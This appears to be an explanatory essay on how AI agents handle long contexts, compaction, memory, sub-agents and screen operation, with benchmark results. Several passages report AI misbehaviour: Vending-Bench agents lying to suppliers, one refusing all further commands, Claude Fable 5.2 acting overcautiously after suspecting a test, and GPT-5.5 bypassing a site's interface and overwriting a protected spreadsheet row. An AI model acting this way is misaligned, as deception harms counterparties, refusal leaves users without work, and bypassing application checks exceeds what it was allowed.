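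The separate scores for accuracy and completeness suggest that models fail in two ways, by leaving out needed information and by contradicting the record. GPT-6.2 Sol has the best accuracy, 98.9%, but its pass rate is outside the top three and so no higher than 41.7%. If accuracy is the share of responses without a contradiction, at least 57% of its responses leave out something they needed. Sonnet 5.5 has the best completeness, 64.8%, but passes only 41.7% of the time, so nearly a quarter of its responses are complete but contradict the record. Some of the difficulty is deciding what a complete answer needs, which takes medical judgment and would remain even if the file were short.

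Anthropic now measures long-context use through programming. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains only ProgramBench, which gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent's context can grow to the full million tokens as it works. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, against 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. This task is closer to real use than a list of random links, but it is a poor measure of context use because the score also depends on programming skill, and an agent that forgets how a function works can reread the file.

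### What length does on its own

Longer tests tend to be harder in other ways too, because they have more places to search and more passages that look relevant. Two studies from 2025 tried to hold the difficulty fixed and change only the length.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) of the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one experiment, they kept the question and the planted sentence that answered it the same and added more text around that sentence. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar to the question. Adding a similar but wrong sentence, such as one about a professor's writing advice when the question asked about a classmate's, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more than adding one.

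They also asked each model questions about a user's past conversations, giving it either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300). Models did clearly better with the short version. Agent developers care about this comparison, though it combines the effect of length with the work of finding the relevant parts.

In another of Chroma's experiments, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, at lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. The task required no searching or understanding, yet accuracy still dropped as the text grew. However, the output grew along with the input, so some of the errors may come from writing a long reply rather than reading a long prompt.

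Du, Tian, Ronanki and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They added filler to short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, keeping the total well within the advertised context window. They checked retrieval separately by having the model recite the evidence. Even when the recitation was perfect, accuracy on the problems fell by 13.9% to 85%, depending on the model and task.

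They then made the filler less and less distracting. Accuracy still dropped when they replaced the filler with blank space or placed all the evidence right before the question. Finally, in open models, they masked the filler so that attention could not reach it. Accuracy fell even then, although the model read exactly the same words as in the short version and only the position numbers differed. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem recovered part of the loss, because the recitation put a fresh copy of the evidence at the end of the input.

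I expect the effect to be weaker in current models, which have had more training on long inputs, but no comparable study has tested this on the models of late 2026.

### Why accuracy falls

The attention formula itself suggests one cause. The weights sum to one, so every additional token takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is 10 points higher than that of each of the n − 1 others. Its weight is

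```
e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1)
```

which comes to 96% for n = 1,000, 18% for n = 100,000 and 2% for n = 1,000,000. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos, Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax Is Not Enough*, proved that attention has to spread out in this way as inputs grow, as long as the scores stay within a fixed range. They also saw it happen in a small model trained to find the largest item in a list, whose attention was sharp at the lengths it had trained on and blurred beyond them.

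Dilution is fixable, however. To keep half the weight, the relevant token's score must be about 7 points higher than the others among a thousand tokens and 14 points higher among a million, so the lead only has to double when the input grows a thousandfold. A model can learn larger leads, and some designs, including Meta's Llama 4, scale up the scores on long inputs. Sparse attention also helps. If an indexer like DeepSeek's passes only 2,048 tokens to the main attention and the relevant one is among them, its weight in the example returns to 91%. These methods may partly explain why retrieval improved so much. Dilution also can't explain the drop that Du and colleagues found with the filler masked, because masked tokens receive no weight.

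That result suggests that token position is part of the problem. Distances between tokens can disrupt the attention weights if they never occurred in training, and perhaps also if they were rare. In a text of 128,000 tokens, 127,999 pairs of tokens are one apart, but only 8,000 pairs are 120,000 apart, and texts of 120,000 tokens or fewer contain no such pairs. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective context of open models was usually no more than half the length they had trained on. The paper's remedy was to relabel positions while the model runs, so that distant tokens appear at distances common in training. This raised the scores of large open models such as Llama 3.1 70B by more than 10 points on long-context tests. Because the models were not retrained, the gain is good evidence that unfamiliar distances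 were causing some of the errors.

A related problem is that models use information in the middle of an input less well than information at the start or end. Every later token can attend to the opening of a text, so information there is picked up repeatedly, and training on ordinary prose rewards attention to the most recent text. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much attention a passage received because of its position alone and subtracted that amount, which raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Position bias seems to have weakened in simple retrieval since 2023, and Chroma found that the position of the planted sentence had little effect.

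Distractors are a separate cause, and the evidence for them is the most direct. When Chroma added them one at a time and kept everything else unchanged, accuracy fell. A wrong passage that resembles the question gets a high attention score for the same reason the right one does, so sharper attention alone doesn't help. The model needs to represent how the two passages differ. MRCR mostly tests this, and Astra's score suggests that the leading models have become good at it when otherwise similar items differ in their order.

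Models are far worse at counting and summarizing than at finding, which a limit on how much information they can combine in one pass would explain. When a model writes the first word of its answer, everything it has gathered from the input has to reach that position through a fixed number of attention heads and layers. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel et al., 2025) formalizes this limit as a cap on the information that can flow from the earlier part of an input to the later part. In this framework, looking up an item requires the same small amount of information however long the input is, but deciding which of two labels is in the majority, or whether a path connects two nodes, requires an amount that grows with the input. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models did well on the problems that the theory classed as easy and often failed on the hard ones, even at small sizes.

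Writing out intermediate steps gets around the cap in principle, because it turns one hard problem into many easy lookups. An agent can go through the receipts one at a time and write down a running total. This takes many more tokens, and the notes are added to the context.

Models have trouble noticing missing information because attention matches tokens that are present, and something absent, such as a missing receipt, has no key to match. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 score of only 69.6% on inputs averaging 5,000 tokens.

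### Which uses are nearly solved

Looking things up in a long text is close to solved for the best models, and that is enough for many practical tasks. In texts of up to about a million tokens, an agent can find a quotation in a contract, an error message in a log or the approved draft among eight in a thread. It can usually compare a handful of specified facts across 100,000 tokens of reports.

Models are still unreliable at tasks that depend on completeness, such as totalling hundreds of items, writing summaries that must include every relevant event, and answering questions when the answer is that something never happened. They follow long chains of references well at a quarter of a million tokens, but noticeably worse at a million. The published evidence is too old to be much of a guide to how well current models find facts that nothing in the question points to.

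An agent's own record has several features that make long input hard for models to use: near-identical screenshots, outdated states of the same form, and values that later steps replaced. For a web research test, Anthropic had the harness summarize Mythos 5's record whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, although the model's window holds a million. This may have been partly to save money, but it also kept the model in the range where it scores best.

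## How agents continue when the context window is full

Long tasks can fill even a million-token window, and developers often stay well below the limit because accuracy falls and costs rise as the context grows. The harness then has to select what to include in the model's context for the next step. It can delete old material, shorten it, or move it to storage that the model can still access. Each method saves space but leads to different mistakes.

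### Dropping old tool results

The simplest method is to delete tool results the agent has already used, such as web pages, file contents and screenshots, which usually take up most of the record. In the expense claim, a screenshot of the inbox is little use after the agent saves the hotel invoice. After the deletion, the model can still see that it opened the inbox and downloaded a file, but not what else was on the screen. If the agent overlooked a second invoice there, its context window no longer shows that the invoice exists.

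Anthropic offers this to developers as context editing, which clears stale tool calls and results as a conversation nears a token limit. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. In a separate 100-turn web search test, it cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exhausted their context. Anthropic doesn't give the baseline score for the 29% improvement, so it could be a rise from 40% to 52% or from 70% to 90%.

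Unlike summarizing, deleting material from the context needs no extra call to the model and cannot introduce a false statement. But each deletion makes part of the cache unusable, so clearing a lot of material occasionally takes less computation than clearing a little at every step.

### Compaction

In compaction, a model summarizes the record so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the record. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details while discarding redundant tool output. It also reloads the five files it used most recently. The standard method in Codex keeps all of the user's messages alongside the summary, according to lin-guanguo's *Codex CLI Context Management Research*. This protects the original request, which a summary might weaken.

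The model writing the summary has to guess what later steps will need. In *GPT-6 Astra Arrives*, Vaughan (2026) lists details that are typically lost in programming tasks: the exact wording of an error message, the reason for abandoning an approach, and which test revealed a new fault.

For example, suppose that at step 20 of the expense claim, the form rejects the train ticket because the PDF is too large. The agent converts it to a photo and uploads that. Five steps later, it notices that the total is wrong, because the form switches a line from euros to dollars whenever someone attaches an image. The agent deletes the photo, splits the PDF into two smaller files and uploads those. At step 40 the harness compacts the record to "Train ticket uploaded as two PDFs. Hotel invoice still to do." Both statements are true, but the record no longer includes the reason the photo failed. At step 45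 the hotel invoice is also too large, so the agent converts it to a photo and files a claim for 412 dollars instead of 412 euros.

Repeated compaction loses more detail, since each new summary draws on the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

Zhang, Hu, Upasani and colleagues (2025) recorded an extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*. A model kept a document of lessons from earlier tasks and rewrote all of it after each task. When the document was 18,282 tokens long, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any lessons. Their remedy was to add and edit individual entries instead of rewriting the whole document.

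### Notes and searchable records

An agent can also save information outside the window while it works. In the example, it could write "Never upload images, because the form switches that line to dollars. Split large PDFs instead" to a file at step 25. If the harness loads that file after compaction, the agent avoids the mistake at step 45.

If the harness has kept the full record, the agent could instead search it for "too large" and find what happened at steps 20 to 25. Searching doesn't require the agent to realize at step 25 that the problem may come up again, as writing the note does, but the agent has to suspect at step 45 that the record contains something useful. Search can recover details that seemed unimportant at the time, but an agent that is confident in its approach may never search the record.

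Codex combines both methods for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra can keep notes across context windows without repeatedly compressing them into one summary, and it can search earlier windows for requirements or test results that it left out of its notes. The feature was experimental when Astra launched in September 2026, and OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default within weeks.

A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, reports that the new mode also has a token budget and a tool called new_context. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, the model can use the budget to see how much room it has left, then pace itself or compact early. With new_context, Codex can start a fresh window and carry on from its notes and history. An agent could use this to change windows between two receipts instead of halfway through a form.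 OpenAI did not publish a measured gain for the method with the launch.

Anthropic published a test result for its memory tool, which lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that the developer controls. On Anthropic's internal search tasks, the memory tool and context editing together improved performance by 39%, compared with 29% for context editing alone. Adding the memory tool therefore raised the score by about 8% relative to context editing alone. The files also persist between conversations, and this test may not capture that benefit.

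Codex has a similar feature that carries preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls from one thread to another. OpenAI's *Memories* warns users not to rely on the feature as the only source of rules that must always apply, and advises keeping those rules in ordinary project documents.

### Giving subtasks to agents with fresh windows

An agent can also avoid filling its window by delegating. It writes an assignment for a sub-agent, a second agent that starts with an empty window, and receives a short report when the work is done. A sub-agent might read 100,000 tokens of email and return a list of five receipts. The main agent's window then holds the list but not the email. However, a sub-agent receives only the information in its assignment. If the main agent doesn't mention that the employer won't pay for alcohol, the sub-agent will include receipts for alcohol in the list.

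Anthropic reported in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 directing several Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so some of the gain probably came from doing more work rather than from keeping irrelevant material out of each context window.

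A report can also be wrong. If a sub-agent reports that it has uploaded a receipt when the upload failed, the main agent will build on the mistake. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, address this by splitting the work among three roles:

- A manager keeps a record of requirements, files and facts and chooses the next subtask, but has no access to the computer.
- An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh window. The harness discards its history afterward.
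- An auditor also starts with a fresh window. It inspects the files or screen without being allowed to change them, and the manager marks a requirement as complete only if the audit supports it.

With the Qwen 3.7-Plus model in all three roles, this design raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screen and command-line work. The baseline was the same model in Claude Code, which also served as the executor's harness. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long desktop workflows, the share of tasks completed in full rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, so the agent still fell short on more than nine in ten. The design adds both fresh windows and independent checking, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

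### Treating the input as data

All of these methods have the model read the material in its window at some point. A recursive language model can leave most of it outside. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced the idea in *Recursive Language Models*. The harness stores the long input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the question and a few facts about the variable, such as its length. The model then writes code to search the input, print parts of it or split it up, and it can call another copy of a model on any piece. For the question of how much the sales team spent on meals last year, the code might be:

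```
total = 0
for receipt in receipts:
    amount = ask_model("If this is a meal, give the amount. Otherwise give 0.", receipt)
    total = total + float(amount)
```

Each call handles a single receipt, which current models do well, and Python adds up the results, so the model never has to keep count across a long text.

On part of Oolong, the test of classifying and counting many short texts, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the input directly and 56.5% as a recursive language model. On a harder version with questions about pairs of entries, its score rose from under 0.1% to 58%. The method also worked on collections of millions of tokens, far more than GPT-5's window could hold.

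The model can still miss anything its code does not select. A search for "restaurant" will not find a receipt that says only "Trattoria da Enzo", and a model that sees one receipt at a time cannot tell that two of them are for the same dinner. So the method seems best suited to inputs that divide into separate items.

Agents already use related methods. Anthropic's *Getting more out of the Claude Platform* (2026) recommends that long-running agents use programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a program that makes many tool calls and returns only the result to the context window. ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind a series of AI reasoning tests, awarded a milestone prize for its latest test to a small open model that stores the state of a game as Python variables and works out its moves by running code.

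### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

That test, ARC-AGI-3, also provides the clearest case of context management changing a model's score. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score and a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

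OpenAI had already explained the difference in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning, which keeps earlier reasoning in the record, and compaction, which replaces the deletion of old messages. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

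Both settings concern what context the model retains. Neither gave it a bigger window, so the improvement came from what the window contained. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens, which is about the same as 175,000 characters here because the text is mostly grids that take one token per character.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
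|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort mostly helps in the standard harness, perhaps because the model has to redo so much of its reasoning, but it makes little difference with the two settings on. Across the runs in which Astra solved a game in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the settings on.

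The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is overstated. The same two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on the standard harness Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, so the model had also improved greatly. The headline is fairer as a criticism of OpenAI's launch table, which compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, although those two models ran in the standard harness and only a footnote gives Astra's. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, later reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness.

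ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all models alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that tests should use the settings its customers use. OpenAI is right when the aim is to predict what an agent can do at work, since nobody has to deploy a model that loses its reasoning after each click. The result is also strong evidence that poor handling of context can cause failures that look like a lack of intelligence. But ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

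### Stored text and changed weights

Notes and summaries leave the model unchanged. An agent that has submitted a hundred expense claims may have built up a useful file of advice, but without that file it is no better at the task than when it started. Continual learning usually means that experience changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some researchers see the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle to broadly competent agents.

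People can read stored text, correct it, delete it or give it to a newer model. But it takes up room in the context window whenever the agent uses it, and it helps only with what the agent can put into words and find again. Changes to the model's weights take up no room in the window and could improve skills that are hard to describe, such as judging where to click in a cluttered program. But they are harder to inspect or undo, and a company that wants its own version of the model has to store and run it separately.

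Text alone can produce large gains on repetitive work. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) let models keep a file of useful strategies as they solved a series of problems. GPT-4o's success rate on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from about 10% to 99% after it found a short Python program that solves the puzzle and saved it for reuse. Few office tasks have a single reusable solution, though, so this result is close to the best case.

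Changing the weights is harder because new training tends to damage old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts with ordinary training, and its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small set of memory parameters that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned just as many new facts.

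In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded material that led to better answers. Without seeing the passage again, the model then answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When it learned many passages in turn, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

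By late 2026, companies were selling systems that improve at a customer's own tasks. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes an automated loop that starts with an open model and changes its training data, harness and weights for one use case. On a test of enterprise operations, Noeri's version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 50.4% of tasks in full at about 2 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35.8% at 39 cents each. On legal work, Noeri's system scored 40.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 18.5%. The company says the gains hold on tasks the systems had not seen. But the loop changes all three components, so the results don't show how much the new weights contributed. It also produces a separate system for each use case, which raises peak ability on that use case more than it raises breadth.

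### A simulated year in business

The longest tests show whether an agent can keep working after its context window has filled many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is easy (ordering stock, setting prices, paying a daily fee), but a run takes more than 20 million tokens.

All the early models had runs that went badly wrong, in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got caught in what the researchers called "meltdown" loops. According to The Decoder, one agent refused all further commands and declared that "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter". Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up. This is evidence against a simple shortage of memory as the cause and suggests that the models failed to recover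 after misunderstanding their situation.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending business for a year, and scores it on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the harness limits the context window to 69,000 tokens and trims it automatically, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Agents therefore have to rely on Andon Labs' note-taking and reminder tools.

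Average final balances in late 2026, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, include:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The averages cover only five or six runs per model, and Astra's is uncertain by about $1,100 either way, so Carbon's lead may be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best result.

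Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices. The leading models therefore now differ less in whether they can keep working for a year than in how well they do business. Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th, is a partial exception. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model knew it was in a test and suspected traps when suppliers failed or customers complained. It placed small orders that missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Its memory was also weak, and Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to its caution.

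Dishonesty also complicates the scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. Astra earned more than any of the three and never lied, so a high balance doesn't require deception.

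Success in a simulation may not carry over to real markets. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Among the businesses listed in December 2026, Santa Picked Up had lost $177 after four sales, and Same Day Funeral Programs had lost $503 after two. These are early figures, and many businesses that people start also lose money at first.

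## How an agent sees and operates a screen

Good notes and summaries help little if the agent misreads the screen or clicks in the wrong place. Each step the agent takes on a screen is a short sequence of operations, and each operation can fail in its own way.

### One click from start to finish

Suppose the agent has opened the claim form and has to enter May 14 as the date of a dinner. The harness first takes a screenshot, which shows only what is visible at that moment. The screenshot leaves out the part of the form below the edge of the window, and it may show a page that is still loading.

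An image encoder then cuts the screenshot into small squares and turns them into tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, for example, one token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a full-HD screenshot takes about 2,700 tokens and a 4K one about 10,500. Many harnesses shrink the screenshot before encoding it. At 1,280 by 800 pixels, it takes only about 1,300 tokens, but small print blurs, and the model may read an 8 as a 3.

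Next, the model works out what state the form is in and what to do. If the date picker is open on April, the agent has to move forward a month before it can choose a day. Mistakes at this step often involve rules that the screen doesn't show. Yu Su, who researches computer-use agents, calls the graphical interface "a lossy rendering of a hidden program" in the essay *Computer Use*. The form might clear the cost code whenever the date changes, and no earlier screenshot would reveal that. Rules also differ between sites. Some shops require customers to log in before paying, while others let them pay first and create an account later.

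Once the model has chosen a target, it has to find the target's exact position, which is called grounding. The model usually writes the action as text, such as `click(612, 388)`. If the harness halved the screenshot's width and height, it has to double these coordinates before clicking, which also doubles any error. In a date picker with cells 30 pixels wide, a click 16 pixels to the left or right of the correct day's center selects the neighboring day.

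The operating system delivers the click to whatever is at that position by then. The harness waits for the program to respond and takes another screenshot. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the test of long desktop workflows, pauses for three seconds after each action. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), Su, Shao and colleagues found waits of 0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts for the original OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks. If the wait is too short, the screenshot may show a half-drawn page, while a long wait wastes time and can miss a brief message. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes an agent that missed a brief message telling users to click "Refresh" after a cache error and kept clicking "Login".

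### Why small icons were hard

For a long time, grounding was the least reliable step. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) measured it on professional software such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of each program captured screenshots during their normal work, drew a box around a target and wrote an instruction for it. The test has 1,581 instructions across 23 applications, and an answer is correct if the point the model chooses falls inside the box. The best model scored 18.9% and GPT-4o scored 0.8%.

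The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test. On a full-HD screen, a square target would be 38 pixels wide at the first size and 204 at the second. Some early models also shrank every image to a fixed size. QwenVL worked at 448 by 448 pixels, where a typical target would be about 12 pixels wide, smaller than one of the 14-pixel squares its encoder uses.

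Icons were much harder to locate than text. The best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found 28.1% of the targets that had text labels but only 4.0% of those without. Instructions often share words with a text label, which an icon lacks. Icons in professional software are also rare in web training data, and the programs are designed for users who already know what the icons mean.

OS-Atlas-7B's score rose sharply, to 40.2%, when Li and colleagues cropped the screenshot to the area around the model's first guess and had it try again. The score reached 48.1% when GPT-4o suggested where to look, using general knowledge (for example, that a "new" button is often near a "delete" button). GPT-4o could therefore predict roughly where things belong, though it could hardly ever point to them itself. Even with this help, the score on icons was only 22.4%, so the targets' small size was not the whole problem.

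*GUI-Spotlight* (October 2025) reported 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a model with 7 billion parameters that narrows its focus step by step. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools. Astra misses about one target in 14 on screens that Li and colleagues chose for their difficulty. An ordinary web form has larger targets, most of them with text labels, so grounding is probably no longer the main obstacle in office work. But ScreenSpot-Pro uses still images and specifies the target, so it doesn't test whether an agent picks the right target or clicks in time.

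### When the screen changes before the click

A hotel booking task in *OSWORLD 2.0* shows how an agent can choose the right target, locate it correctly and still miss. The user asks the agent to open the page for Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up, which a person can close easily, covers part of the search results and keeps moving. In one run, the agent saw the pop-up in the upper right, located its "Close" button and clicked there, but by the next screenshot the pop-up was in the lower left. Later it was in the middle right, and the agent kept missing.

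The paper concludes that more reasoning cannot make up for the delay when a target moves continuously. That is true of clicking the pop-up, but an agent may not need to click. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address for bookings and sent the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs is developing a system for operating screens, so it has an interest in showing that current agents avoid using the screen.

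The average delay between observation and action on OSWorld is 6.51 seconds. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which such a delay can cause failure:

- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- **Stale:** the agent acts on an old screenshot although a newer one is available.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it but wrong when it reaches the program.
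- **Late:** the action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

One of the simple tasks used to test remedies for outdated screenshots required the agent to click a moving balloon. With the balloon moving at 8 pixels a second, Qwen3.8-27B missed every time when it aimed at the position in its first screenshot. It hit every time when the harness replaced its coordinates with the latest observed position just before the click. The model took equally long in both cases, so only the age of the information differed.

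Restarting the model with a new screenshot can add enough delay to make a click miss. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click always hit it, but the click after a restart always missed. Updating the coordinates works only while the intended action is still right. If a trading signal switches from buy to sell, the model has to decide again. Chen and Wang also wrote a separate update method for each task, and following a balloon is easier than finding a displaced button on an unfamiliar page.

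Su and colleagues took a more general approach, using a small second model to monitor the screen while the main model reasons. The second model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. Simple rules use the answers to interrupt the main model, cancel a click whose target has changed, or end a wait early. On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent outside reasoning from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The main model's reasoning took most of the total time, so the total fell by only 8%.

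The watcher also cut the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. So most timing errors on ordinary desktop tasks seem to waste time without causing failure. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger of two agents and did not change with the smaller one. These gains could be due to chance. An interrupted model has to restart its reasoning, so the method can't keep up with a screen that changes faster than the model can reason.

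Another option is to record the screen between steps. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) does this by comparing pixels, which takes less than a millisecond, and then checking the changed frames more closely. The agent receives the important frames with its next observation, so it can still read a message that has already disappeared, but it can't correct a click it has already sent. When Su and colleagues tested a version limited to screenshots, the extra images raised the larger agent's model costs by 52% without improving its success on OSWorld.

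### Several actions from one screenshot

An agent can also save time by batching, or planning several actions at once. From one screenshot of the claim form, it might click the amount field, type "412", press Tab and type the cost code. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, batching cut Claude Opus 4.8's average from 191 steps per task to 103, with between four and five actions in each step. Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks with batching, and Opus 4.7 about five more. The cost per task fell by only around 5%.

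With batching, however, the agent carries out later actions without seeing the results of earlier ones. If an error message appears after the agent enters the amount, the cost code may end up in the wrong field. Batching therefore suits stable forms better than pages that change unexpectedly.

Faster models and harnesses shorten each step instead. OpenAI says Astra with an updated Codex harness finishes tasks from Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did before. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. But even if a six-second delay is cut in half, a moving pop-up has time to move before the agent clicks on it.

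### Pixels, page structure, code and tools

An agent has four main channels for operating software, and each has gaps:

| Channel | What the agent works with | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | File contents, hidden settings and anything else the screen doesn't show |
| Accessibility tree or page source | A text list of elements, with names and often positions | Detail inside pictures, video or a remote desktop, and the meaning of buttons without labels |
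| Shell and code | Files, commands and network requests | Programs that offer no way to script them, and unsaved work held only in an open window |
| Application interfaces, such as MCP | Functions that a developer has written for agents | Any function that nobody has written |

The accessibility tree is a description of the screen that programs provide for screen readers and similar aids. If it lists "May 14" as a button, the agent can select that entry and the harness can look up its position, so the model doesn't have to produce coordinates. This method depends on how well the program labels its elements, and the text for a complicated page can take more tokens than a screenshot.

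Code is usually far more efficient than clicking for work such as renaming 200 files, but it can bypass the checks and structure that an application provides. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 edited the data inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. As *MCPWorld* (2025) describes, the harness connects to a server and gets each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model receives this list and calls a tool by name, and the harness returns the result. An expense system might offer a tool called "add_line" that takes a date, an amount and a cost code, so the agent would not have to open the date picker.

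Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, measured how much such tools help. They used 361 OSWorld tasks and provided 158 tools for seven applications. At every step, the agent could either call a tool or use the screen. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks more efficient and would not do so for the other 111. With a limit of 50 steps, success rates were:

| Agent | Screen only | Screen and tools |
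|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Agent S2.5 (o3 with a separate grounding model) | 47.1% | 49.5% |

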